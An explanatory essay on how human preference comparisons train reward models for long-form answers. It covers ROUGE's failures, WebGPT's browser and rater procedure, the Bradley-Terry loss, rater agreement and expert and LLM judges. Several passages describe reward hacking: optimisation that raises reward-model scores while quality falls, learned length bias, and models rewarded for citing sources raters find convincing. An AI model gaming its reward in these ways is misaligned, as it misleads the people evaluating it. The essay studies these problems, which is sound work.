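# What human preference comparisons reward when they train models to write long-form answers

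## Long-form answers, comparisons and reward models

A long-form answer is an answer of a paragraph or more to an open question, for which no single correct text exists. Developers have used human comparisons to train many of the systems that write such answers. In each comparison, a human rater reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, or that they are equally good. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments and gives any new answer a score. The developers then train the system to write answers that score highly, so the qualities that raters prefer shape how it writes.

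The best documented case is a question-answering system with a web browser that OpenAI built in 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) describes the system's training in detail. The method is still widely used, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls it the standard framework for fitting language models to human values.

### Why automatic scores failed

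A program can check a short answer, such as the year a treaty came into force, by comparing the model's output with the recorded answer. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers that share few words, so a program that checks for only one of them will mark down the rest.

Researchers ran into this problem with ELI5, a dataset that Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations in simple language. It holds about 272,000 questions, mostly of the why and how kind. The answers average 130 words, compared with about three in SQuAD, a well-known dataset of short-answer questions. For each question, Fan and colleagues used the answer with the most votes as the one to match, although 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that passed their test of validity.

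Fan and colleagues scored models' answers with ROUGE, a family of measures of how much a text's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. They acknowledged that good answers to the same question can differ widely, but found the average score over a whole dataset useful for ranking related models.

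Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that this average was a poor measure of answer quality. Their system led the public ELI5 leaderboard, with a ROUGE-L of 24.4 on the validation questions. But an answer that just repeated the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two retrieval-based systems of the time, RAG (16.1) and BART + DPR (18.5). A random answer from the training set, written for a different question, scored 16.2. The longest human answer to each question scored 21.2, lower than their system, yet volunteers who compared the two chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

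In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already found the same problem with summaries. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs when ordinary models had written the summaries. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from better models trained on human feedback.

Krishna's volunteers, most of them computer science graduate students, needed about two minutes to compare a pair of answers and often knew too little about the topic to tell whether an answer was correct. Their votes were also little help in working out where an answer came from. The system hardly used the Wikipedia passages it was given. When Krishna and colleagues replaced them with random passages, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and the volunteers split 40% to 33% between the two versions, with the rest ties.

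Developers have since moved from word overlap to LLM judges, language models that compare or score answers in place of people. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists earlier findings that these judges are biased towards longer answers, neat formatting and answers that give no sign of how sure the writer is. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on outputs that average more than 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas earlier tests typically stayed under 500.

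Researchers still usually test such a judge against human preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic score for research reports with the choices of expert readers. The score matched the experts' choices on 51.6% of pairs. The experts matched one another on 55.0%, counting a tie against a preference as a disagreement. The automatic score did nearly as well as a second expert, but agreement between the experts was itself low.

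### What a browsing system does

WebGPT made answers easier to fact-check by showing its evidence. It gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a summary containing the question, the passages collected so far, its past actions and the text of the current page. It responds with one command, which can search Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase in the page or quote an extract. When it quotes, the program stores the extract with the page's title and domain name as a reference. Browsing ends when the model issues the command to answer, or when it reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the references. The model then receives the question and the references and writes an answer with numbered citations. A rater can check the answer against the quoted passages without researching the topic from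 scratch. The "deep research" products that Hwang and colleagues studied follow the same basic process, with more planning and far more documents.

### From votes to a score

A model can learn to operate such a browser by imitation. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using it to answer questions and trained GPT-3 to copy them. But imitation rewards resemblance to what a person did, which is only loosely related to quality, and Nakano and colleagues thought it unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance.

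Liu and colleagues point out that choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. Raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of their votes was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which no obvious scoring rule existed. In some of the tasks, people also found it easier to compare two clips than to give one an absolute score.

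WebGPT followed the method that Stiennon and colleagues established for language. The developers take a question, sample two answers from their models and ask a rater which one is better. WebGPT's raters made around 21,500 comparisons, of which about 16,000 were used to train the final reward models. To build a reward model, the developers copy the language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number, the score r.

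The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to votes:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For one comparison, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual result:

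loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

| Score gap | Predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Take an answer that leads by 2 points. If it wins, the loss is small and the scores barely move. If it loses, the loss is about seventeen times as large, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Over thousands of votes the scores settle where the predictions fit the results, so that answers with a lead of 1 point win about 73 times in 100. (A tie enters WebGPT's training as half a win for each side.)

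The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores for answers to the same question. Adding 5 points to all of those scores changes no prediction, so a score is high or low only relative to another answer's score. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, then A leads C by 2, and raters should pick A over C about 88% of the time. But if raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its sources, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

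### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The system samples n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This needs no further training, but it takes more computation for every question.

Reinforcement learning changes the answering model itself. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Since a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

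R = r(answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer))

Here P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer much more likely, the answer needs a high score to offset the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into a single way of writing.

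In WebGPT, best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitation model's only 58% of the time. One of several reasons Nakano and colleagues suggest is that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge the findings with hindsight. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, which is hard to explain by imitation alone.

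Both methods select for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers to optimise the score to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and at the extreme, higher scores went with worse summaries.

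### What a vote can teach

In training, a comparison consists of a question, two answers and a result. WebGPT's interface also let raters record other judgements, but only the overall verdict was used to train the reward model. Comparisons therefore encode values in a statistical sense, where a value is any property that counts in an answer's favour. The reward model can learn to reward any property that correlates with winning, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

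A reward model can learn to favor a property that raters didn't care about. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate answer, regardless of length, and that answer happens to be the longer one in 70 of 100 pairs. A reward model that could measure length but not detect accuracy would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer 0.85 points higher, because sigmoid(0.85) is 70%. Best-of-64 would then pick long answers.

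Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways in which this happens. The unwanted property may predict the winner directly, or it may predict the winner because it correlates with real quality, as length does in the made-up case. Either way, the problem comes from the kind of pairs that raters saw, so more votes on the same kind of pairs will not fix it. Moya and colleagues work with a simplified model and with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the loss has the same logistic form. They propose adding pairs of equal quality that differ only in the unwanted property, with either answer equally likely to count as the winner.

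Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When an edit had both improved a summary and shortened it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length and style as irrelevant to true quality and proposes a reward model that filters them out. Treating them as irrelevant is a design choice, and a reader who wants a thorough explanation may well disagree with it.

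Stated criteria are the qualities raters are instructed to reward, while revealed criteria are those their recorded votes favour under statistical analysis. WebGPT's instructions stressed relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references, but such instructions affect a reward model only through the votes.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured a similar gap between people's stated priorities and their ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much various qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then scored responses from 1 to 100. Helpfulness and factuality ranked highest among the stated priorities, each averaging about 89 out of 100. Across 29,347 rated responses, length was the feature most strongly associated with scores, although it was never mentioned in the survey. Among responses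 to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher. People who rated a quality as more important did not, on average, give more weight to the textual feature meant to measure it.

This does not show that people misjudge what they want, because the textual features were often poor measures of the qualities they represented. For example, the density of numbers and capitalised words, used to measure factuality, was barely related to how factual people found a response. When Chen and colleagues replaced these features with other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others found strong in it. Length also seems to be a real preference for some people, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight. But half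 of the responses had 57 words or fewer, so the size of the length effect may not hold for answers of several paragraphs.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether a vote records a preference at all. They argue that people often respond without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. People disagree more about whether a response is harmful than about whether an explanation of the tides is good. Still, a rater choosing between two long answers on an unfamiliar topic may also be making up a preference on the spot, and the loss gives that vote the same weight as any other.

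## What the WebGPT raters were asked to value

Raters with no real view on two answers may make one up on the spot. OpenAI tried to limit this by giving WebGPT's raters a video, a detailed instruction document and a seven-step procedure, which Nakano and colleagues designed to make each comparison as unambiguous as possible. Dunn (2024), in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, found no other human evaluation procedure nearly as detailed. Raters for InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, using criteria that Dunn found generally ambiguous. Raters for GopherCite, a DeepMind system that quotes its sources, judged whether answers were plausible and supported. But when Dunn worked through the WebGPT procedure, many cases were ambiguous or led to misleading final ratings.

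### The questions and the answers

OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons, of which 21,068 (98%) used questions from ELI5. The rest used school science questions (161), trivia questions (134), or requests to fact-check a different model's answer to an ELI5 question (185). So almost all the votes are about explanations of things Reddit users were curious about. When a post's title was only a topic, such as "gravity", OpenAI put "Explain:" in front of it.

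The answers came from models of several sizes, mostly the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained these models in various ways and collected many of the comparisons to evaluate them or tune their settings. It then reused those comparisons for the reward model to avoid wasting data. OpenAI hadn't chosen the pairs to isolate a single quality, so two answers could differ in sources, length, accuracy and style at once, and a reward model can easily learn to reward the wrong property from such pairs.

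Each answer came with the passages its author had collected while browsing. OpenAI removed Reddit and Quora from the search results and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the Reddit answer to it. A model therefore had to build its answer from other pages instead of copying one from Reddit.

At the end of the project, OpenAI released all 19,578 comparisons it had marked as suitable for training a reward model. Each comparison is a pair of records, one per answer. A record contains the question, the quoted extracts with their page titles and domain names, the answer, and a score between −1 and 1 for how strongly the rater preferred it. The two scores add up to zero. Nakano and colleagues describe the answers as model-written, though in their notes on the release they allow that some may be human-written.

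The records have no field for the raters' other judgements, such as which claims lacked support or which sources seemed unreliable, so anyone who wants to know why an answer won has to infer it from the text. The reward model was similarly limited to the question, the extracts and the answer, so its only evidence of a source's trustworthiness was the page's title, its domain name and the quoted words.

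### Seven steps

Nakano and colleagues print WebGPT's answer to a randomly drawn ELI5 question about why people came to regard some words as "bad" and unfit for polite company. The answer is a single paragraph with three citations, and it shows what the procedure required.

Raters first read the question. They could flag it and skip the rest of the task if it made no sense or if nobody should answer it. Late in the project, OpenAI removed these flags because it felt raters were overusing them.

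Next, the rater read one of the answers and its references. The references here are three passages from one Vermont Public Radio page, one from the University of Virginia's news site and one from the language-teaching company Babbel.

The rater then judged the trustworthiness of only the references the answer relied on. WebGPT cited only the radio station's page, which quotes Benjamin Bergen, a professor of cognitive science, so the rater would not need to rate the other two sites.

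In the fourth and most laborious step, the rater marked each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question. The first claim in WebGPT's answer is that we have all learned not to use certain words in public. It has no citation, but a rater could accept it as common knowledge. A later claim, that each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families, appears in nearly the same words in the cited passage. The final claim is that people often use bad words when they feel strong emotions. The passage supports this too, but the question was why society disapproves of such words, so a rater might well mark the claim as well supported but only loosely relevant.

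After doing the same for the other answer, the rater compared the two on how much unsupported and irrelevant information they contained, how useful their information was at each level of support, and how coherent they were. Every comparison used a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". Finally, the rater weighed everything and compared the answers' overall usefulness on the same scale, and only this overall rating was used in training.

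For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, only the overall rating was required. OpenAI later made the ratings for coherence and unsupported information compulsory too. Marking up claims in some comparisons may have led raters to read more carefully in the rest, but many of the votes could have come from people who only read the two answers and picked one.

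### Five criteria in order

For the overall rating, OpenAI encouraged raters to use their best judgement, but to give rough priority to these criteria, in descending order:

1. Whether the answer contains unsupported information.
2. Whether it answers the core question.
3. Whether it offers additional helpful information, which need not answer the question directly.
4. How coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors.
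5. How much irrelevant information it contains. In extreme cases this can count for more.

Because support ranks first among the criteria, raters should prefer an incomplete answer with support for every claim to a fuller answer with one unsupported claim, even if that claim is true.

Read strictly, this rule disadvantages long answers. Suppose each claim a model makes independently has a 5% chance of lacking support. An answer with five claims then has a 77% chance of containing no unsupported claims (0.95^5), and an answer with fifteen has a 46% chance (0.95^15). The 5% is made up, but at any constant rate, longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. The preference for additional helpful information gave raters a weaker reason to favour long answers, since such information usually makes an answer longer.

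The rating criteria put answering the core question above additional information, so a short answer that explains the matter should beat a collection of well-sourced facts around it. But they also put it below support from sources. Read literally, this order favours a perfectly sourced answer that misses the point over one that explains the matter but adds a single unsupported remark. The rating was for overall usefulness, though, and an answer that misses the point is of little use, so raters had to resolve the conflict with their own judgement.

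Raters were also asked to value additional information above coherence, so a rough answer with more useful content should beat a smoother one with less. Citation errors matter as much as coherence and much less than missing support. A wrong reference number is presumably a small fault if the right passage appears under another number, but a claim with no supporting passage fails the most important criterion.

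Irrelevant information was the lowest priority in the raters' instructions, so padding normally hurt an answer less than any other fault. But raters could easily disagree about what counted as padding, because additional information could be helpful without answering the question directly. One rater might credit WebGPT's answer for the sentence about strong emotions, while another might mark it down for digressing.

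An invented example shows how the criteria combine. The question is "Why do onions make you cry?" Answer A explains that cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes, and cites a suitable source. Answer B gives the same explanation with an equally good source. It also says that chilling the onion first reduces the effect, and cites a source for that. It then says, without a source, that red onions make you cry the most, and ends with a sourced sentence about onions in ancient Egypt.

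| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported information | None | Claim about red onions | A |
| Core question | Answered | Answered | Equal |
| Additional helpful information | None | Tip about chilling | B |
| Coherence and citation errors | Clear, no errors | Clear, no errors | Equal |
| Irrelevant information | None | Sentence about Egypt | A |

On a strict reading, A wins because of one short claim about red onions. B would win if that claim were removed, since a helpful tip outranks a stray sentence about Egypt, or if the rater considered the claim common knowledge. One borderline decision about a minor remark can therefore reverse the vote.

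Now suppose A describes how to avoid crying but never explains why it happens. A still ranks higher under the strict order, but a sensible rater would probably choose B. The instruction to use best judgement allows that choice, so we can't assume that the votes came from applying the list mechanically.

Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's lead authors, discussed the trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post that explains part of the motivation for the project. He proposed aiming, over the next few years, for a text assistant that almost never makes a "negligent falsehood", meaning a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to tell. His rough target was for 99.9% of the assistant's unhedged claims to be free of this fault in ordinary use. That goal fits the priority list given to WebGPT's raters,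 which put unsupported information at the top. But Hilton also wrote that it was unclear how to balance truthfulness against helpfulness, and that existing proposals were not precise enough to train on. Raters still needed instructions, and the priority list was OpenAI's provisional answer.

The list has no separate criteria for truth, length, tone or simplicity. Truth counts only through whether claims are supported, and length only through what the extra words contain. The questions come from the forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), where people go for original, simplified explanations, but Nakano and colleagues deliberately left both qualities out of the criteria.

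### Why raters judged support

Raters judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. OpenAI did not require them to research whether the claim was true, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

Nakano and colleagues give three reasons for relying on references, one of which is accuracy. A claim can be technical, subjective or vague, and a rater who is not an expert may have no good way to find out whether it is true. Comparing the claim with a passage is much easier. Krishna's volunteers, who did not have such help, often knew too little to tell whether an answer was correct.

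Another reason is to reduce noise in the raters' judgments. It is much easier to write clear rules for checking a claim against a source than for checking an arbitrary claim against the world. With clearer rules, raters should agree more often, so a reward model can learn from fewer comparisons. The last reason is transparency. Developers can inspect the whole browsing process, and users can check the sources for themselves.

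The argument from accuracy is strong, but references only make it easier to judge whether a claim is supported, and a supported claim can still be false. A human demonstrator who answered the question about bad words wrote that one racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries" and cited dictionary.com, whose page uses the same phrase. Taken literally, the phrase means at least 20,000 years, yet a rater who trusts dictionary.com should still mark the claim as supported. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge a more serious danger, that the procedure rewards models for picking references that raters will find convincing.

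The argument about noise is also plausible, but WebGPT does not report an experiment in which raters judged the same answers with and without references, so it is unclear how much of the raters' agreement was due to the references.

Some exception for common knowledge is hard to avoid, because otherwise an answer would need a citation for the fact that onions are vegetables. But Dunn objects that people's ideas of common knowledge and common sense vary wildly and are often not very accurate. Dunn also says WebGPT's category of common knowledge included facts that a person could quickly look up, which fits poorly with a procedure meant to spare raters from doing research. Dunn dropped both categories from the stricter procedures in the same study.

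Those procedures had a different purpose, however. Dunn wanted to be extremely sure that a single claim was true, to test whether people could judge "debate", a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue and a human settles the last, simplest point. For that purpose, it is acceptable to reject many true claims in order to keep out a false one. A person who asks why onions make them cry would gain little from a citation after every sentence. Still, the objection applies to WebGPT wherever raters disagreed about what counts as common knowledge, because the most important criterion depended on that judgment.

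### Which sources to trust

A reference counts as support only if it is reliable, so source ratings directly affect the top criterion. Two raters who agree about what a passage says but disagree about whether the website is reliable may also disagree about whether the claim is supported.

Nakano and colleagues say that rating the trustworthiness of sources involved difficult judgement calls, and they do not expect everyone to agree with theirs. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI said it had to decide what makes a source reliable, which claims are too obvious to need support, and how to weigh accuracy against qualities such as coherence. It called for research across disciplines to find criteria that are both practical and sound. OpenAI also doubted that the model had learned much of this nuance, since the model still made basic errors.

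The rules may still have helped. Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and it did better than GPT-3. The researchers attribute the improvement to the system's incentive to prefer reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their instructions. The result does not separate the two, so Bing may account for some of the improvement.

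WebGPT also failed some of these questions because it trusted bad sources. One question was whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish would bring success, and WebGPT began by asserting that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect it made such errors because TruthfulQA's questions differ from those on ELI5. They propose training on questions chosen to make the model fail, with close attention to how raters judge the sources. That seems reasonable, because if most of the pages behind the ELI5 answers were reliable, raters would have had few chances to penalise a bad one, however good their instructions were.

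Better rules are also hard to write. Dunn drew on guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians, Wikipedia's guidelines and interviews with librarians. Their general advice is to check a claim against several sources that are trustworthy for that kind of information. Major news organisations are credible on current events but less so on science or history. Better sources for a scientific claim are a specialised encyclopedia or a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in a reputable journal.

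Dunn turned this advice into four procedures and tried to find false claims that would pass them. The procedures ranged from requiring one reputable source to requiring several, plus another that the rater had to find independently. False claims passed all four. One that passed the strictest was that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition, the paranormal ability to foresee events, exists. Dunn found direct or indirect support for it in a reference dictionary, a Canadian public broadcaster's article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics. Dunn suspects that sceptics seldom use the word "precognition", so a search for it mostly finds sources written by believers.

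Dunn's example shows that a rater can follow strict rules about sources and still approve a false claim, and WebGPT's raters did not have to look for further sources. Because Dunn built the example to defeat the rules, and counted a source as support whenever someone could reasonably read it that way, it does not show how often raters would approve false claims in ordinary answers.

### Two tests with different instructions

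OpenAI compared its best system, which generated 64 answers and kept the best, with two kinds of human writing. The first was answers by the demonstrators, who had used the same browser. Raters followed the detailed procedure for this comparison. Nakano and colleagues considered this fair because the demonstrators' instructions had stressed very similar criteria.

The other test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want, and that citations would reveal which answers were WebGPT's, since Reddit answers seldom have any. They therefore removed all citations and references, and hired new raters who did not know the detailed instructions and gave them much shorter ones.

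| | Against demonstrators | Against Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Seven steps and five ordered criteria | Three ratings and a short list of questions and answers |
| References | Shown | Removed |
| Checking of facts | Against the references | With a search engine |
| WebGPT preferred | 56% | 69% |

Under the minimal instructions, raters were to consider which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who had asked the question. The instructions did not rank these qualities. Unlike the detailed procedure, they also required raters to look up any claim that was not obvious, because answers might contain "subtly incorrect or fabricated information".

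Most of the remaining guidance dealt with awkward cases. Raters were not to click on links. If a question was ambiguous, they were to choose the most likely meaning. An answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president. This helped old Reddit posts, which might otherwise have lost only because of their age.

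Both percentages count a tie as half a win. On the same basis, Krishna and colleagues' system scored 23% against Reddit answers. WebGPT's 69% is much higher, but even its smallest version used substantially more computation than their system.

Nakano and colleagues nonetheless find the 56% more meaningful. They argue that accuracy is hard to assess without references, even with a search engine, because many claims require expertise. Minimal instructions, they say, also make it harder to know why a rater chose one answer over another.

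WebGPT's style is close to the demonstrators' but different from that of Reddit users, so removing the citations did not fully disguise its answers when raters compared them with Reddit's. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that raters were not allowed to open, which may have counted against those answers.

Their remaining reason is that Reddit's users were often trying to do something different, or hardly trying at all. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers. For the question about bad words, the highest-voted answer recommends a podcast that it says covers the history, psychology and science of swearing. The answer doesn't explain any of these itself, so beating it is little evidence of how good WebGPT is.

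These are good reasons to discount the 69%, but the test against demonstrators also has a weakness. The reward model that chose WebGPT's answers was trained on comparisons made under the same procedure as the test. WebGPT's answers had therefore been selected to meet the criteria they were judged on, while the demonstrators had read similar instructions but had no reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts. OpenAI reports that WebGPT's answers and the demonstrators' were about equally accurate, so greater accuracy is unlikely to explain WebGPT's lead.

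The Reddit test was less affected by that problem. Its raters had seen neither the five criteria nor any citations, yet they preferred WebGPT by a wide margin. WebGPT's appeal therefore can't have depended entirely on visible references or on raters who knew what OpenAI wanted. But OpenAI also changed the competing answers, the raters, the instructions and the display of references between the two tests, so we can't tell from the gap between 56% and 69% how much the detailed instructions affected the votes.

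## Who the raters are and how far they agree

OpenAI gave its detailed instructions for WebGPT to 56 people. Ten freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, supplied about a quarter of the demonstrations and comparisons, and 46 contractors from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the rest. The five most productive people did about half of all the work. If the same was true of the comparisons alone, those five people supplied about half of the data used to train the reward model.

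Most of the contractors who compared answers for Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI had at least an undergraduate degree. The team gave applicants a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. It paid raters by the hour, so they had little to gain by rushing. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, five times as long as Krishna's volunteers needed, and the full set took roughly 3,600 hours. In surveys, the vast majority of contractors said they enjoyed the task, though a significant minority found it repetitive. DeepMind also screened its raters for GopherCite, while other projects have relied on volunteers or researchers.

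### What 73% agreement means

Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. Because the researchers had designed the procedure, the similar rates suggest that most of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the judgement, and that few raters had misread the instructions.

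Ties complicate these figures because OpenAI counts half an agreement when one rater picks an answer and the other calls a tie. If two raters give the same verdict on six pairs out of ten, opposite verdicts on two, and a tie against a choice on the other two, their agreement rate is 70%. The rule matters because ties made up about 26% of the 17,598 WebGPT comparisons that Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*.

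A rater who tossed a coin for every pair would score 50% on average, matching half of the other rater's choices and earning half a point for each of the other rater's ties. Two raters who guessed at random but called a tie on 26% of pairs would score about 53%, because their ties would sometimes coincide. So 73% is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Ties aside, very different situations can produce that figure. If every pair has a better answer and each rater spots it 84% of the time, two raters will agree on 73% of pairs, either because both are right (0.84²) or because both are wrong (0.16²). They will also agree on 73% if the better answer is obvious in 46% of pairs and they choose at random in the rest, since they will match on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others.

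Whether more votes are worth paying for depends on why raters disagree. If they make independent mistakes about a real difference in quality, a majority of three will find the better answer 93% of the time. If they are guessing because neither answer is better, the majority vote is also a guess. WebGPT's disagreements are probably a mix of the two. Apart from the shared tasks, OpenAI generally collected one vote per pair, so we can't tell from its data which disagreements more votes would have settled.

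### What experts look for

Because a degree alone doesn't make someone an expert, Xu and colleagues hired 13 people with both degrees and work experience in the fields they were to judge: biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. Thirty-five people had tried the task in a paid pilot, but most either fell short of the requirements or didn't want to continue.

The experts compared pairs of answers to 140 recent questions from ELI5 and a Reddit forum for historians. In 75 pairs, one answer was a popular human answer and the other was written by GPT-3 without a browser. The other 65 paired a popular human answer with a less popular one. The experts had to choose the better answer, say whether the choice was difficult and explain it in a paragraph. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes.

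The experts preferred GPT-3's answers to the popular human ones 62% of the time, on average across the seven fields. GPT-3 won 90% of the time in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the questions were the most complex and the human answers averaged 356 words. Most fields had only ten such pairs and one to three experts, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, a reward model trained on economics questions might well learn something different from one trained on history questions.

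Xu and colleagues read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 optional comments by WebGPT's raters to find out what had decided their votes. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations, while WebGPT's raters mentioned it in 20 comments. The experts named completeness as a deciding reason 12 times, and WebGPT's raters did so 6 times. WebGPT's raters were much more likely than the experts to decide on conciseness or specific detail, which a person can judge without knowing the subject.

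Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of accuracy, which is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. The two groups judged different questions. The experts' explanations averaged 174 words and the WebGPT comments 46, so the experts had more room to mention any given quality. The experts' form also asked whether each answer contained factual errors and whether it covered every part of the question. Having just read those questions, they would naturally write about accuracy and completeness.

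In both groups, the most common deciding reason was how easy the answer was to follow, and the two groups gave it equally often. WebGPT's instructions placed ease of reading under coherence, the fourth of five criteria. The raters who left comments may not be typical, but their comments suggest that readability mattered more in practice than its official rank implied.

Two experts on a subject who judged the same pair of answers chose the same one only about 80% of the time. In one case, the question was how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to waves combining in the ocean. One physicist rejected that answer because water in an ocean wave moves up and down, whereas air in a sound wave moves back and forth along the wave's path. Another physicist preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. Both had read the answer correctly,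 but they disagreed about whether an explanation for beginners should put accuracy or clarity first.

Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement is not a failure by either expert, and that a single overall score for an answer is therefore not meaningful. The second claim is too strong. Agreement of 80% with no ties is well above chance, so an overall vote carries information about quality. But the vote doesn't show which of the two physicists' reasons a reward model should learn from.

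### When experts rank research reports

Current systems write reports that take far longer to judge. Hwang and colleagues studied whether votes on such reports are a sound way to check an automatic benchmark. The benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, uses an LLM judge to score reports on computer science questions. The judge scores how many of the expected points a report covers, how many of its paragraphs are relevant, how many of its claims are fully supported by their citations, and how many of its citations support the claims they are attached to. The overall score is the average of these four scores.

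Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, were the study's human raters. For each of 200 questions, they read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preferences, with ties allowed. Each set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings give three pairwise comparisons per question, or 600 in total, and two experts judged each comparison.

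The benchmark's scores matched the experts' choices on only about half of the pairs, but did better at ranking whole systems. Hwang and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports.

Much of the mismatch comes from one system, Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth and the LLM judge ranked second. Without it, the system-level figure rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that they made Elicit's reports worse by converting every report to a common format. They may be right, but with only six systems, removing any badly misplaced one would raise the figure considerably. The votes therefore give moderate support for using the benchmark to rank systems, but little for using it to judge single reports.

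The votes were even less useful for checking the four separate scores. In a smaller part of the study, four of the experts chose questions close to their own fields and rated each report on the four qualities before ranking it. The judge's score for coverage matched their overall preference in only 25% of pairs but matched their own ratings of coverage in 58%. The judge was measuring coverage tolerably well, but coverage didn't decide the experts' preferences.

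Hwang and colleagues then had the experts write questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. Agreement between the judge's overall score and the experts' preferences fell from 65% to 57%. They conclude that an LLM judge is more like someone who knows the field than someone who knows the exact topic. But the two rounds had only 60 and 75 pairs, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The second round also had different questions, an extra expert and a replacement for Elicit.

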